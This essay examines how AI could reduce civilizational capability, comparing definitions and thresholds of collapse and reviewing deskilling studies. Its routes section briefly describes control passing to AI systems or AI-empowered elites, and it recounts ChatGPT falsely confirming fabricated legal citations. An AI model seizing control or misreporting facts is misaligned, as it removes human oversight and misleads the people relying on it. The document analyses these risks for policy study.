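# Civilizational capability loss from AI: what counts and how it would be measured

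## What civilizational capability is and how AI could reduce it

Civilizational capability is what humanity can do through its people, knowledge, equipment and institutions, such as growing food, treating disease, generating electricity, making discoveries, settling disputes and rebuilding after a flood. It differs from what humanity produces in a given year. A capability loss is a large, lasting fall in this ability, though definitions differ on how large and how lasting it must be. Most people could survive such a loss. Artificial intelligence is one possible cause. Someone could use an AI system to wreck infrastructure, people could lose skills they have handed over to machines, or most people could lose their say in decisions.

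### Stocks, functions and outputs

An electricity grid illustrates the division into stocks, functions and output on a small scale. Its stocks are the control-room operators and line crews, their skills, the lines and transformers in service and in storage, and the rules and organizations that decide who runs which plant and who pays. Its functions are to supply power and to restore it when something breaks. Its output is the electricity that reaches customers, measured in kilowatt-hours. The same division applies to a civilization, which has more functions (feeding and healing people, supplying power, making discoveries, making decisions and repairing what breaks).

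Output is the easiest of these to observe, but it doesn't reliably track capability. A storm that blacks out a region for two days cuts output to zero, but the grid still has its crews, spares and control room, and it recovers by the end of the week. If the power company instead sells its spare transformers and doesn't replace senior operators when they retire, output stays the same and costs fall. The grid has still lost capability, but nobody notices until a transformer burns out and there is no spare to replace it.

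Transformers make a good test because large ones take a long time to build. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, uses severe solar storms as an example of how to manage a risk, and lists stockpiles of high-voltage transformers among the options for limiting the damage. A stockpile adds nothing to this year's output and is valuable only because of what it could allow the grid to do after a disaster.

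Counting stocks can also mislead, because they work in combination. Ten spare transformers restore nothing if the people who knew how to install them have left. Ideally, one would measure the state of the function, which for a grid means how much power it could deliver, under which conditions, and how quickly it could do so again after damage. The ability to repair is especially important because it largely determines whether a loss in any other function lasts. With it, a country might recover from a power failure within a month. A country that loses this ability first may notice nothing for years, until ordinary breakdowns start to cause lasting losses.

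### Scientific, economic and institutional capacity

We can sort capability into three domains. Scientific capacity is the ability to make discoveries and keep understanding earlier ones. Economic capacity is the ability to produce goods and services and get them to the people who need them. Institutional capacity is the ability to make collective decisions, carry them out and correct them.

An electricity grid depends on all three domains. Engineers need to understand why a fault in one substation spread to forty others. Factories need to wind the transformers, and suppliers need to provide copper, steel and heavy transport. A regulator needs to set standards, and someone with recognised authority needs to decide which districts lose power when supply runs short. Failure in one domain tends to spread to the others. If the regulator stops working, investment in spare parts may stop too, and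 a few years later the problem looks economic. The boundaries between domains are therefore somewhat arbitrary, but they are useful because the evidence for a decline in science looks very different from the evidence for a decline in government.

Civilizational capability concerns what humanity as a whole can do, so a local failure counts mainly if it spreads or if similar failures happen everywhere at once. When one country's grid fails, for example, its neighbours can lend crews and equipment. The risk of widespread failure is one reason AI draws attention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint that classifies ways AI might contribute to a global catastrophe, notes that if essential institutions come to depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated.

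### Why a death toll is not enough

Willis and colleagues call mortality alone "an insufficient metric" for catastrophe. They argue that an event could kill few people compared with extinction and still destabilise government and social structures so badly that civil society stops functioning. They would call that a catastrophe, and they add that a framework based only on lives lost could miss opportunities to manage it. A death toll is still a natural first measure, because deaths can be counted and people are one of the stocks.

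For example, suppose an attack on the power grid destroyed most of a continent's large transformers in one night. Few people might die in the first days, but water pumps, refrigeration and payments would stop. They would stay unreliable until factories built replacements, which the factories could do only if they had power.

Civilization can also withstand very large numbers of deaths. Willis and colleagues cite roughly 10 million deaths a year from cancer and more than 20 million from cardiovascular disease, and note that civilization has persisted. These losses are terrible, but they occur at a fairly steady rate each year, and institutions have had time to adjust.

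A lasting breakdown would probably kill a great many people eventually, but a death count would register it only after the chance to prevent much of the harm had gone. The mortality scale in the RAND assessment covers only deaths within a few years. Some losses might never appear in a death count. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a large, healthy population could have permanently lost its influence over events, while the survivors of an extraordinarily deadly disaster might still have a workable route to recovery. They describe humanity's condition with three separate entries, $(S_{\text{bio}}, C_{\text{civ}}, H_{\text{agency}})$, for biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency. They don't claim that the entries share a scale or can be added into a severity score.

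Willis and colleagues use four categories of consequence: mortality, ecosystem instability, societal instability (disruption of economic and governance systems) and "reduced human capability". The last term, which they take from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, refers to people's well-being, such as bodily health, affiliation with others and control over one's surroundings, rather than to what a civilization can do. They deliberately do not give it a precise definition or measure. Societal instability is the closest of the four to a loss of civilizational capability, but the match is only partial because none of the categories explicitly covers science. If the world forgot how to develop vaccines, that loss would count in this scheme only later, through the deaths and disorder that followed.

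### Three routes to a loss

**AI could reduce civilizational capability suddenly, through misuse or malfunction.** AI tools can speed up the steps of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to exploit development, and so reduce the time, money and expertise that a sophisticated operation takes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026). Willis and colleagues note that attackers already target the industrial control systems that run power grids, and that AI gives them new openings, such as corrupting the training data of intrusion-detection software or sending fake discount notices that push customers to use power at peak hours. Software can also cause sudden damage without an attacker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a glitch in its new trading software. Code can damage physical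 equipment too. The Stuxnet worm reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of service at an Iranian enrichment plant, a case that Chin (2025) uses as an analogy in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. There is therefore evidence for the initial damage, although neither precedent involved modern AI. The claim that the damage would spread across many systems and outlast repair efforts still rests on argument. Willis and colleagues think that this depends more on how weak and interconnected those systems already are than on any revolutionary power of AI.

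**Slow loss through reliance.** Suppose that a grid company gives forecasting and dispatch to an AI system because it does both better than the staff. The operators practise less, recruits never learn the manual procedure, and after some years the company stops training anyone in it. Delivered power holds steady or improves, but unaided capability shrinks. Unaided capability is what people and institutions could still do if the AI systems they rely on disappeared. The evidence in the assessment by Willis and colleagues concerns automation complacency, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it carefully. Early research was often on aviation and navigation, but the tendency also occurs in medicine, military systems and driver assistance. The assessment gives the example of a lawyer who filed a brief citing non-existent cases after asking ChatGPT whether they were real and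 being told they were. This evidence shows that people check less when a machine seems reliable, but not that they, let alone a whole society, have lost the skill to work without it. Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for sudden failure after slow entrenchment. Markets took years to move to automated high-frequency trading, and then US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value within minutes. The indices rebounded in less than half an hour, so the case supports the claim that failure can be sudden, but not that the loss would last.

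**Most people could lose control** over whom the grid serves even if it runs perfectly, with full crews and plenty of spares. Control could pass to a small group that uses AI to rule (Chin mentions surveillance that helps authoritarian regimes) or to the AI systems themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each delegation is reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge or reverse a decision. People might keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Sienicki and Sienicki are explicit that delegation alone doesn't produce this result, because people may keep real decision rights and the ability to replace the system. A related argument, gradual disempowerment, is that people whose labour AI has displaced could lose their livelihoods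 as well as their autonomy. Chin observes that arguments about a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system typically don't spell out the physical steps that would lead to catastrophe. In 2024, Willis and colleagues went further and described such scenarios as thought exercises, with no compelling evidence that one could occur within 30 years. AI has changed a great deal since then, so their verdict now deserves less weight than the gap Chin identifies.

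This last route is supported almost entirely by argument, and it is also the hardest to classify as a capability loss, because output could grow throughout. Whether humanity has lost capability then depends on whether we count what the machines and their owners can do, or only what people at large can still bring about through their own institutions. If we count only what people at large can do, the deciding function has failed even though everything else works.

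The routes can also make one another worse. A common heuristic in national security work, which FAS applies to AI, treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI-assisted attackers raise the threat, and reliance on AI raises the vulnerability, because the same attack does more damage when nobody can run the control room by hand.

### What Congress asked for in 2022

A U.S. law comes fairly close to requiring an assessment of capability loss. Congress enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, and it is now in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that would result in human extinction, so a collapse that humans survived but never recovered from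 would count only as a global catastrophic risk. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies, which is the category where Willis and colleagues place AI.

An earlier bill, which the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* summarises, would have created an interagency committee for the task. The final law gives it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, with a first report due within a year and another every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, each report must include:

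- expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately
- an analysis of the most concerning threats, and a comprehensive list that extends to very unlikely ones
- an explanation of what limits the assessment and how further research or resources could overcome those limits
- a forecast of whether, and why, the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

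The RAND assessment responded to this mandate. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI-enabled catastrophe, and they called its likelihood deeply uncertain.

A second part of the law requires a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure are down, possibly including energy, water, transport, communications and health care; that state and local governments are equally affected or largely inoperable; and that the military cannot help much. These assumptions describe lost functions and broken institutions, and include no casualty figure.

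Willis and colleagues nonetheless treat response and recovery as inapplicable to AI because they consider the pathways to catastrophe too undefined to plan for. That seems hasty, since much of the preparation is the same whatever the cause. A crew restoring a grid needs trained operators and spare transformers whether a solar storm or corrupted software brought it down. The cause does matter in some cases. For example, an attacker who is still inside the control system poses a different problem from a storm that has passed.

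No agreed measure of civilizational capability exists. Congress wrote "set back" without specifying from what level or by how much. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no universal numerical threshold for civilizational collapse. In their view, anyone assessing a collapse empirically must first choose which functions matter, then find out how far each has fallen, and say in advance how much recovery would be enough. In practice, one has to use indicators, which are observable quantities taken as signs of a capability that can't be observed directly. For the grid, these might be minutes of outage per customer, spare transformers in storage, and the number of operators who have restarted a dead network in a drill. The three can easily move in different directions. For example, outages could reach a record low in the same year that the last spare transformer is taken from storage. Combining the indicators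 into a single number requires deciding how much each should count and what baseline to use.

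## Definitions of capability loss and their thresholds

Most definitions of a civilization-scale loss come from research on ancient states, climate change and global catastrophic risk, where the usual word is "collapse". Researchers disagree about what has to fall: political structure, the ability to meet people's basic needs, industrial know-how, or population and income. They also disagree about how far it has to fall, how fast and for how long. Only some researchers are willing to put numbers on these thresholds.

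### What has to be lost

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave one of the most influential definitions of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988): "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, explain that Tainter's complexity has two dimensions, how unequal people's access to resources is and how many different social roles there are. A society with a rich ruling class and thousands of professions is therefore highly complex. It collapses when it drops a whole level, as when a nation-state breaks up into chiefdoms. Tainter gives examples of levels but no rule for telling where one ends and the next begins.

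The definition comes with a theory of why societies collapse. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules. The early additions take few resources and bring large benefits, while later ones take more and bring less. Eventually the society has too little in reserve to survive a shock, or its members decide that the structure is no longer worth the resources it takes.

AI could push Tainter's two dimensions of complexity in opposite directions. If AI systems replaced most of a country's translators, clerks and engineers, the country would have fewer kinds of social role, which Tainter's definition counts as a loss of complexity. If the owners of those systems also became much richer, inequality would rise, which counts as a gain. The definition has no rule for weighing one change against the other, and neither dimension measures whether anyone can still repair the electricity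 grid.

Steel and colleagues object that shedding complexity can save a society. Tainter himself wrote that the Byzantine Empire was rejuvenated in the seventh century after it sharply cut its government and reorganised its economy around self-sufficient manors. Under a literal reading of his definition, this rescue was a collapse. He could reply that Byzantium never lost a full level of complexity. Steel and colleagues think this reply misses the point, because simplifying can't be the same thing as collapse if it is sometimes a way to avoid collapse.

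Steel and colleagues raise a similar objection to definitions based on political fragmentation. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on worst-case climate change, defines societal collapse as significant fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly rapid, lasting and large loss of capital and of the system's identity. Steel and colleagues point out that decentralisation can make a society more sustainable. Their example is rooftop solar panels with batteries, which let households and communities make their own decisions about electricity. Such a grid is more fragmented than one with a single control room, but it may be harder to black out through one piece of corrupted software. Rooftop solar doesn't meet the full definition, since no state fails and no capital disappears. Steel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that a feature that can make societies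 safer is a poor basis for the concept of collapse.

The ecologists Graeme Cumming and Garry Peterson proposed a stricter test in 2017, which Steel and colleagues summarise. It has four criteria:

- **Identity:** the system's key actors, components and interactions disappear.
- **Speed:** this happens within about 25 years.
- **Lost capital:** the losses of things such as population, food sources and economic output are substantial.
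- **Duration:** the loss is long-lasting.

This test usefully separates speed from duration. A stock-market crash that reverses within an hour meets the speed criterion but not the one for duration. But Steel and colleagues argue that replacing fossil fuels by 2050 would meet all four criteria. Oil companies, pipelines and tanker fleets would vanish, shareholders would lose a great deal of money, and nobody could easily reverse the change. A successful switch to AI could also meet them if whole professions disappeared within 25 years and the skills people had spent decades acquiring lost their market value. One could answer that lost capital should be counted net of whatever replaces it. The energy transition would then no longer be a collapse, since solar farms would replace refineries. For AI, the net loss would depend on whether AI systems that people can't do without are a full replacement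 for people who could do the work themselves.

The speed criterion causes a separate problem for AI, because it would exclude even a complete loss of operators' skills if the loss happened gradually over forty years. In their assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis and colleagues define civilization collapse as a "relatively rapid" process of social and political disaggregation. Yet they also write that the continued integration of AI into critical infrastructure might lead to collapse through slowly accumulating harm, and they include such slow harms in global catastrophic risk. Since reliance on AI is one of the main routes to a capability loss, it seems better to record how quickly a loss happens than to require that it be rapid.

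### Definitions based on what a society can do

The philosophers Daniel Steel and Kian Mintz-Woo developed the main alternative with several co-authors. In 2022, they and Tyler DesRoches defined civilization collapse as the loss of a society's capacity to maintain essential governance functions, especially security, the rule of law and the provision of necessities such as food and water. In 2024, Steel and colleagues broadened this to a reduction of collective capacity that causes "a pervasive and difficult-to-reverse loss of basic functionality".

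They explain collapse with the example of a house that falls down. The house no longer provides shelter, the damage affects the whole building rather than one room, and the owner can undo it only by rebuilding. The same test applies to a single system within a society, such as trade, which collapses when buyers and sellers widely lose the ability to make exchanges and the loss lasts. Society as a whole collapses when failures spread from one system to the next until it can no longer meet the population's basic needs. The central government is only one of these systems, so a state can fail without the society collapsing.

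Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, argue that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its population. At the global scale, this would mean more than four billion people. They add that the list of basic needs may grow, for example to include access to newly invented medicines, so what counts as a loss can change over time. A modern country that could no longer obtain antibiotics would have lost a capacity that a medieval town never had. If people come to depend on an AI system for diagnosis, losing it could count in the same way.

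This approach fits AI much better than the complexity definitions do, because it concerns what a society can do rather than how many offices and professions it has. It is still narrower than civilizational capability. Like RAND's categories, it would count the loss of the ability to develop vaccines only once people fell ill.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defines collapse as society losing the ability to create most industrial and post-industrial technology. This covers some of what the basic-needs definition misses, and it suggests fairly concrete questions, such as whether anyone can still build a large electrical transformer from raw materials. But a peaceful farming society with plenty to eat would count as collapsed under this definition, while a world in which a few people used AI to rule everyone else would not, as long as the factories kept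 running.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer the broadest list in their October 2026 preprint. They define civilizational collapse as a large and "persistent" fall in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that today's global civilization depends on. They also separate how long a loss lasts from whether anyone can reverse it, since capacities might stay low for centuries and still be recoverable. The phrase "difficult-to-reverse" blurs this distinction, because a country might undo a loss that is very difficult to reverse within three years by devoting half its workforce to the task.

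The four capacities cover most of civilizational capability, with science presumably falling under technology. But Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold, so two people could accept their definition and still disagree about whether a given event meets it. This omission is defensible because nobody knows how much capacity a global civilization needs.

### Numerical thresholds

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the clearest numerical thresholds. It defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting more than a decade. Bostrom notes that 15% is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War combined. A 50% fall in world GDP would also be larger than any on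 record.

Bostrom chose this level to identify when a danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures, such as much greater surveillance or a far stronger form of global government. He thought a threshold well short of extinction would do. He didn't derive the numbers from a theory of when civilizations stop working.

Kemp and colleagues use two population thresholds. "Global decimation risk" is the probability of losing at least 10% of the global population, and "global catastrophic risk" is the probability of losing 25%. In both cases the event must also severely disrupt critical global systems, such as food, within years or decades. They intend 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without. They admit the cut-offs are partly arbitrary and call them heuristics. Their definition of societal collapse does not include a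 numerical threshold.

Because Bostrom's definition joins its criteria with "or", an event that killed few people but halved world output for fifteen years would qualify as devastation. It couldn't meet either of Kemp and colleagues' population thresholds, which require the deaths as well as the disruption. A very deep capability loss could therefore fall outside their definition of global catastrophic risk if most people survived.

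Willis and colleagues discuss a much lower threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. The 1918 influenza pandemic meets it, as do several wars and famines. They object that the threshold seems to exclude gradual processes and leaves out harms such as damage to government stability. They use it alongside other measures.

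California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law specifies.

| Threshold | Deaths | Same share of about 8.2 billion people | Economic loss | Required duration |
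|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | – | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident |
| Paper submitted to the UN office | More than 10 million | – | More than $10 trillion | None |
| Kemp and colleagues, decimation | 10% or more | 820 million | None, but critical systems severely disrupted | Within years or decades |
| Kemp and colleagues, catastrophe | 25% | 2.05 billion | None, but critical systems severely disrupted | Within years or decades |
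| Bostrom | 15% or more | 1.23 billion | World GDP down more than 50% | More than ten years, for the GDP test |

If world output is roughly $110 trillion a year, Bostrom's economic test implies a loss of more than $550 trillion over the decade, over half a million times the figure in SB 53. The two thresholds don't conflict, because SB 53 concerns which dangers a company must plan for and disclose, and it would be odd for a state to wait until a billion people were at risk. But a company's report on "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is not necessarily about the collapse of civilization.

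A lower threshold would still miss some larger losses. If most grid operators around the world forgot how to work without AI, there might be no incident until the AI failed. Bostrom's economic test has a related weakness, because GDP measures output, which can rise while capability falls.

### RAND's scale

Willis and colleagues rate each danger in four categories of consequence rather than setting a single cut-off. They rate mortality only by a rough death count, in steps from "millions or fewer" through tens and hundreds of millions to "billions or more". They give ecosystem instability, societal instability and reduced human capability separate ratings for intensity, geographic extent and duration.

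The scale rates extent as regional or less, continental, hemispheric, or global, and duration as months or years or less, decades, or centuries or more. Intensity depends on the category. An ecosystem can suffer less-than-significant degradation, significant degradation, a shift to a fundamentally different equilibrium, or destruction. For societal instability, the scale has no such levels and lists only economic losses "of varying extents" and governance failures "of varying degrees", so it is vaguest in the category closest to civilizational capability.

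"Reduced human capability" in Nussbaum's sense concerns people's well-being and control over their lives rather than productive capacity, and either can decline without the other. A government that used AI to watch and direct everybody could severely reduce human capability while its factories and laboratories did better than ever. If a region's machine-tool industry closed, the region could lose productive capacity even though its residents stayed healthy and free.

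Willis and colleagues call capability loss the hardest of the four categories to define clearly, because it raises the questions of what it means to be human and what people would collectively regard as a reduced state. The scale runs from a less-than-significant loss of some capabilities to the complete loss of all of them. The category is still useful for thinking about AI because it covers disempowerment even when nothing else has gone wrong.

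Rating intensity, extent and duration separately is probably the most useful part of the scheme. It distinguishes a brief global failure from a permanent regional one, a difference that a single severity score would hide. But the duration steps are too coarse for many purposes. A six-month loss and a six-year loss fall into the same step, even though a generation of apprentices could go untrained over six years.

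### Four cases

The table below shows how the definitions differ by applying them to three historical cases and a hypothetical one. In the hypothetical case, every large electricity grid in the world fails on the same day, and engineers restore most of the supply two years later. Most factories, libraries and technical specialists survive. The verdicts are judgements, and several are arguable.

| Definition | Black Death | Great Depression | Soviet breakup | Two-year global grid failure |
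|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainter: complexity | Mostly no; kingdoms and professions survived | No | Unclear; one state became fifteen, but all were states | Only if states broke down |
| Cumming and Peterson: four criteria | No; great loss of life, but most institutions kept their identity | No; most key actors survived | Yes for the Soviet system, no for the world | Capital lost; identity and duration uncertain |
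| Steel and colleagues: basic functions | Perhaps in the worst-hit places | No for most countries | Arguable for some regions and services | Yes, if most people lacked water or food and recovery was hard |
| MacAskill: industrial technology | Doesn't apply; no industry to lose | No | No | Probably no; production stops, but the know-how survives |
| Sienicki and Sienicki: four capacities | Doesn't apply; concerns contemporary civilization | No | No at global scale | Large; depends on what "persistent" means |
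| Bostrom: 15% dead or GDP halved | Depends on the death estimate | No | No | Yes if about 1.2 billion die, or output stays low for a decade |
| Kemp and colleagues: 10% or 25% dead, with disruption | Depends on the death estimate | No | No | Disruption yes; deaths uncertain |

Whether the Black Death meets the numerical thresholds depends almost entirely on which estimate of the death toll one uses. If about 400 million people were alive in the 1340s, a common rough figure, Bostrom's 15% threshold is 60 million deaths, and Kemp and colleagues' 10% and 25% thresholds are 40 million and 100 million. Common estimates of the toll run from about 25 million, a low figure for Europe alone, to 200 million for Eurasia and North Africa. A toll of 25 million meets none of the thresholds, 50 million meets only the 10% threshold, 75 million also meets Bostrom's, and 200 million meets all three (assuming,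 for Kemp and colleagues, that critical systems were severely disrupted too). Kemp and colleagues describe a 25% loss as unprecedented, which is true only if the toll was below about 100 million.

The Great Depression meets almost none of these thresholds, which is a useful check on them because few people would call it the end of a civilization. Bostrom puts the fall in world GDP at an estimated 15% or less, with most of the recovery coming within a few years, though he mentions that some models suggest a long-lasting drag on trade. On the RAND scale, the fall in output would count as global in extent but at the lowest level for duration.

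The Soviet breakup shows how much depends on whether a threshold applies to the world or to a single country. The Soviet Union had roughly 290 million people in 1991, a little over 5% of the world's population. Even if all of them had died, the toll would have been far below Bostrom's 15%. A global threshold can't detect the collapse of one country, even a very large one. Within the country, the Communist Party's rule and central planning disappeared within a few years and have not returned. Any proposed set of indicators should therefore detect Russia's economic decline after 1991, whether or not one calls it a collapse.

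The grid failure is the hardest case, and the closest of the four to what people fear from AI. It would be global and extremely intense, but its duration would fall in RAND's lowest step. It would also not meet Bostrom's economic test if output recovered along with the power. Whether it counted as devastation would then depend on how many people died for lack of clean water, food and medicine. That number depends partly on how well governments ration fuel and move supplies, which is an institutional capability. If an advanced AI model had caused it in one of the ways SB 53 covers, the failure would probably pass that law's threshold within hours.

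For AI, a sensible approach is to name the function at risk and report separately how far it fell, across what area and for how long, because no single row of the table would work as a general measure. Readers can still apply a threshold afterwards. Someone planning emergency water supplies has good reason to choose a much lower threshold than someone deciding whether to support a world government.

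### Whether a collapse has to be bad

If collapse means a loss of hierarchy or central control, some collapses seem beneficial. Steel and colleagues point out that the breakup of colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would count as a collapse, though most people would celebrate it. They argue that researchers need to specify what is harmful about collapse before generalising from past cases. Otherwise, researchers may end up protecting present inequalities in the name of preventing disaster.

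A defender of the complexity definition could reply that it is meant to describe what happened and leaves for later who gained or lost. This is reasonable for an archaeologist, but less so for anyone deciding which outcomes AI policy should prevent. A defender could also reply that decolonization may not have reduced complexity at all. Each new country acquired its own ministries, courts and diplomats, so the total amount of political organization may well have risen. This second reply works only if complexity is measured for the world or the former colony, since the empire itself clearly lost its structure.

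The capacity definition handles the example more easily. The end of colonial rule is a collapse only where people lost the means to meet their basic needs, and evidence can be used to check whether they did. Steel and colleagues reason the same way about the end of the classic Maya period, between 900 and 1000 CE. Some scholars cite the loss of population to argue that drought and declining soil fertility caused key regions to collapse. Others say that only a class of warring divine kings fell. Steel and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on why the population shrank. Starvation, disease and war would point to a collapse, while migration in search of better opportunities would point to adaptation.

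In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who also led the *Climate Endgame* paper, argues that early states and empires often rested on domination, and that many of their subjects were better off after they fell. Part of his evidence is that people seem to have grown taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. If he is right, counting lost palaces, cities and tax offices will systematically overstate the harm of collapse.

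Skeletons from after a collapse belong mostly to survivors and their descendants, who may have eaten better partly because fewer people shared the land. Their gains don't cancel the losses of those who died. An average can also hide losses among people who depended on what had disappeared, such as town-dwellers who needed grain imported by sea.

Kemp expects a modern collapse to do more harm than earlier ones. Many people in earlier societies could feed themselves without the state, whereas most people now have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure, and modern states have nuclear weapons. In the terms used here, a peasant household had a good deal of unaided capability and lost less of it when the empire fell. His historical argument is therefore a good reason not to treat the fall of a government as a capability loss in itself, but it gives little reason to think people would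 cope if the systems that supply food, water and power failed.

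## Capability that depends on AI

Suppose a country uses AI to produce five times as much as before, but could produce only a third of its original output if the AI stopped working. Whether it has gained or lost capability depends on which of three quantities is measured. Total output is everything that people and AI systems produce together. Directed output is the part that people effectively direct, meaning that they choose its aims, understand it well enough to notice a serious mistake, and can change or stop it. Unaided capability is what people could still produce without the AI.

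### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. A country's grid companies employ 1,000 engineers, who each complete ten studies a year to check that a new power plant or line won't overload the network. The companies then adopt AI and stop replacing most of the engineers who retire.

| Illustration only | Before AI | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
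| **Total output** (studies a year) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Studies each engineer can properly direct | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| **Directed output** | 10,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Studies each engineer could complete without AI | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| **Unaided capability** | 10,000 | 8,100 | 3,600 |

Over ten years, total output rises fivefold, while directed output falls by 10% and unaided capability by 64%. Directed output is 80% higher after five years because checking a study takes less time than producing one, so measuring only at that point would suggest that AI had given the engineers more control. Directed output later falls because fewer engineers remain and the studies have become too complicated to check quickly.

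Neither fall is inevitable. If the companies had kept all 1,000 engineers, at the skill per person shown in the last column, directed output would be 15,000 and unaided capability 6,000. Much of the damage in this example comes from having fewer engineers. Experiments on skill wouldn't show that part, because they measure individuals' skill and not how many people ever trained.

Whether the companies have lost capability depends on whether the country needs a high average output or a guaranteed minimum. On average they are far better off with AI, since their output would drop back to 10,000 studies a year only if AI were unavailable about 86% of the time. But suppose the grid becomes unsafe with fewer than 5,000 studies a year. Without AI, the engineers could meet that minimum after five years but not after ten. The minimum might also rise, because a country that gets 50,000 studies a year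 may build a network too complicated to run on 5,000.

It seems reasonable to count dependence on AI as a capability loss if people can no longer meet an essential need without AI and there is a realistic chance that they will have to. If either condition is missing, the country has merely specialised.

### Testing what people can do without AI

The most direct way to measure unaided capability is a withdrawal test: taking the AI away and seeing how much people can still do. The test needs a baseline from before people used AI, since a gap between aided and unaided performance may show only that AI helps. It also needs a stated duration, because a hospital might cope without AI for a day by postponing appointments, but not for a year.

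*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experienced doctors did worse without AI after they had started using it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

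The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, is observational, and the clinics got busier during the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do much of the looking. The fall was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's change could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they were initially highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

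Even if AI caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience probably didn't forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Attention might return within days of switching the AI off for good, whereas a lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to distinguish between the two.

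Experts disagree about whether this matters if AI finds more disease anyway. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre when the study came out described both sides, and noted that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. The Polish data don't clearly show that AI found more. The detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it in the same period, but 28.4% before the clinics had AI. After adjustment, the difference between the AI examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant. Earlier randomised trials together found that AI raised detection by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if the doctors in those trials also did worse on days without AI, part of the apparent benefit came from a weakened comparison group.

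People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. One group had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience.

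Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise stayed mentally engaged, and from 24% to 39% in the three where they left more of the work to the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions. The groups were also very small, since only about 26 people were split among the six patterns.

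This is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study, but for a narrower outcome. The quiz covered only one library, and it came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Nor does it show that anyone lost a skill they already had. Two earlier experiments that Shen and Tamkin summarise don't show this either, because people who did better at writing or data analysis with AI and then lost the gains had learned little from it but hadn't necessarily become worse than before.

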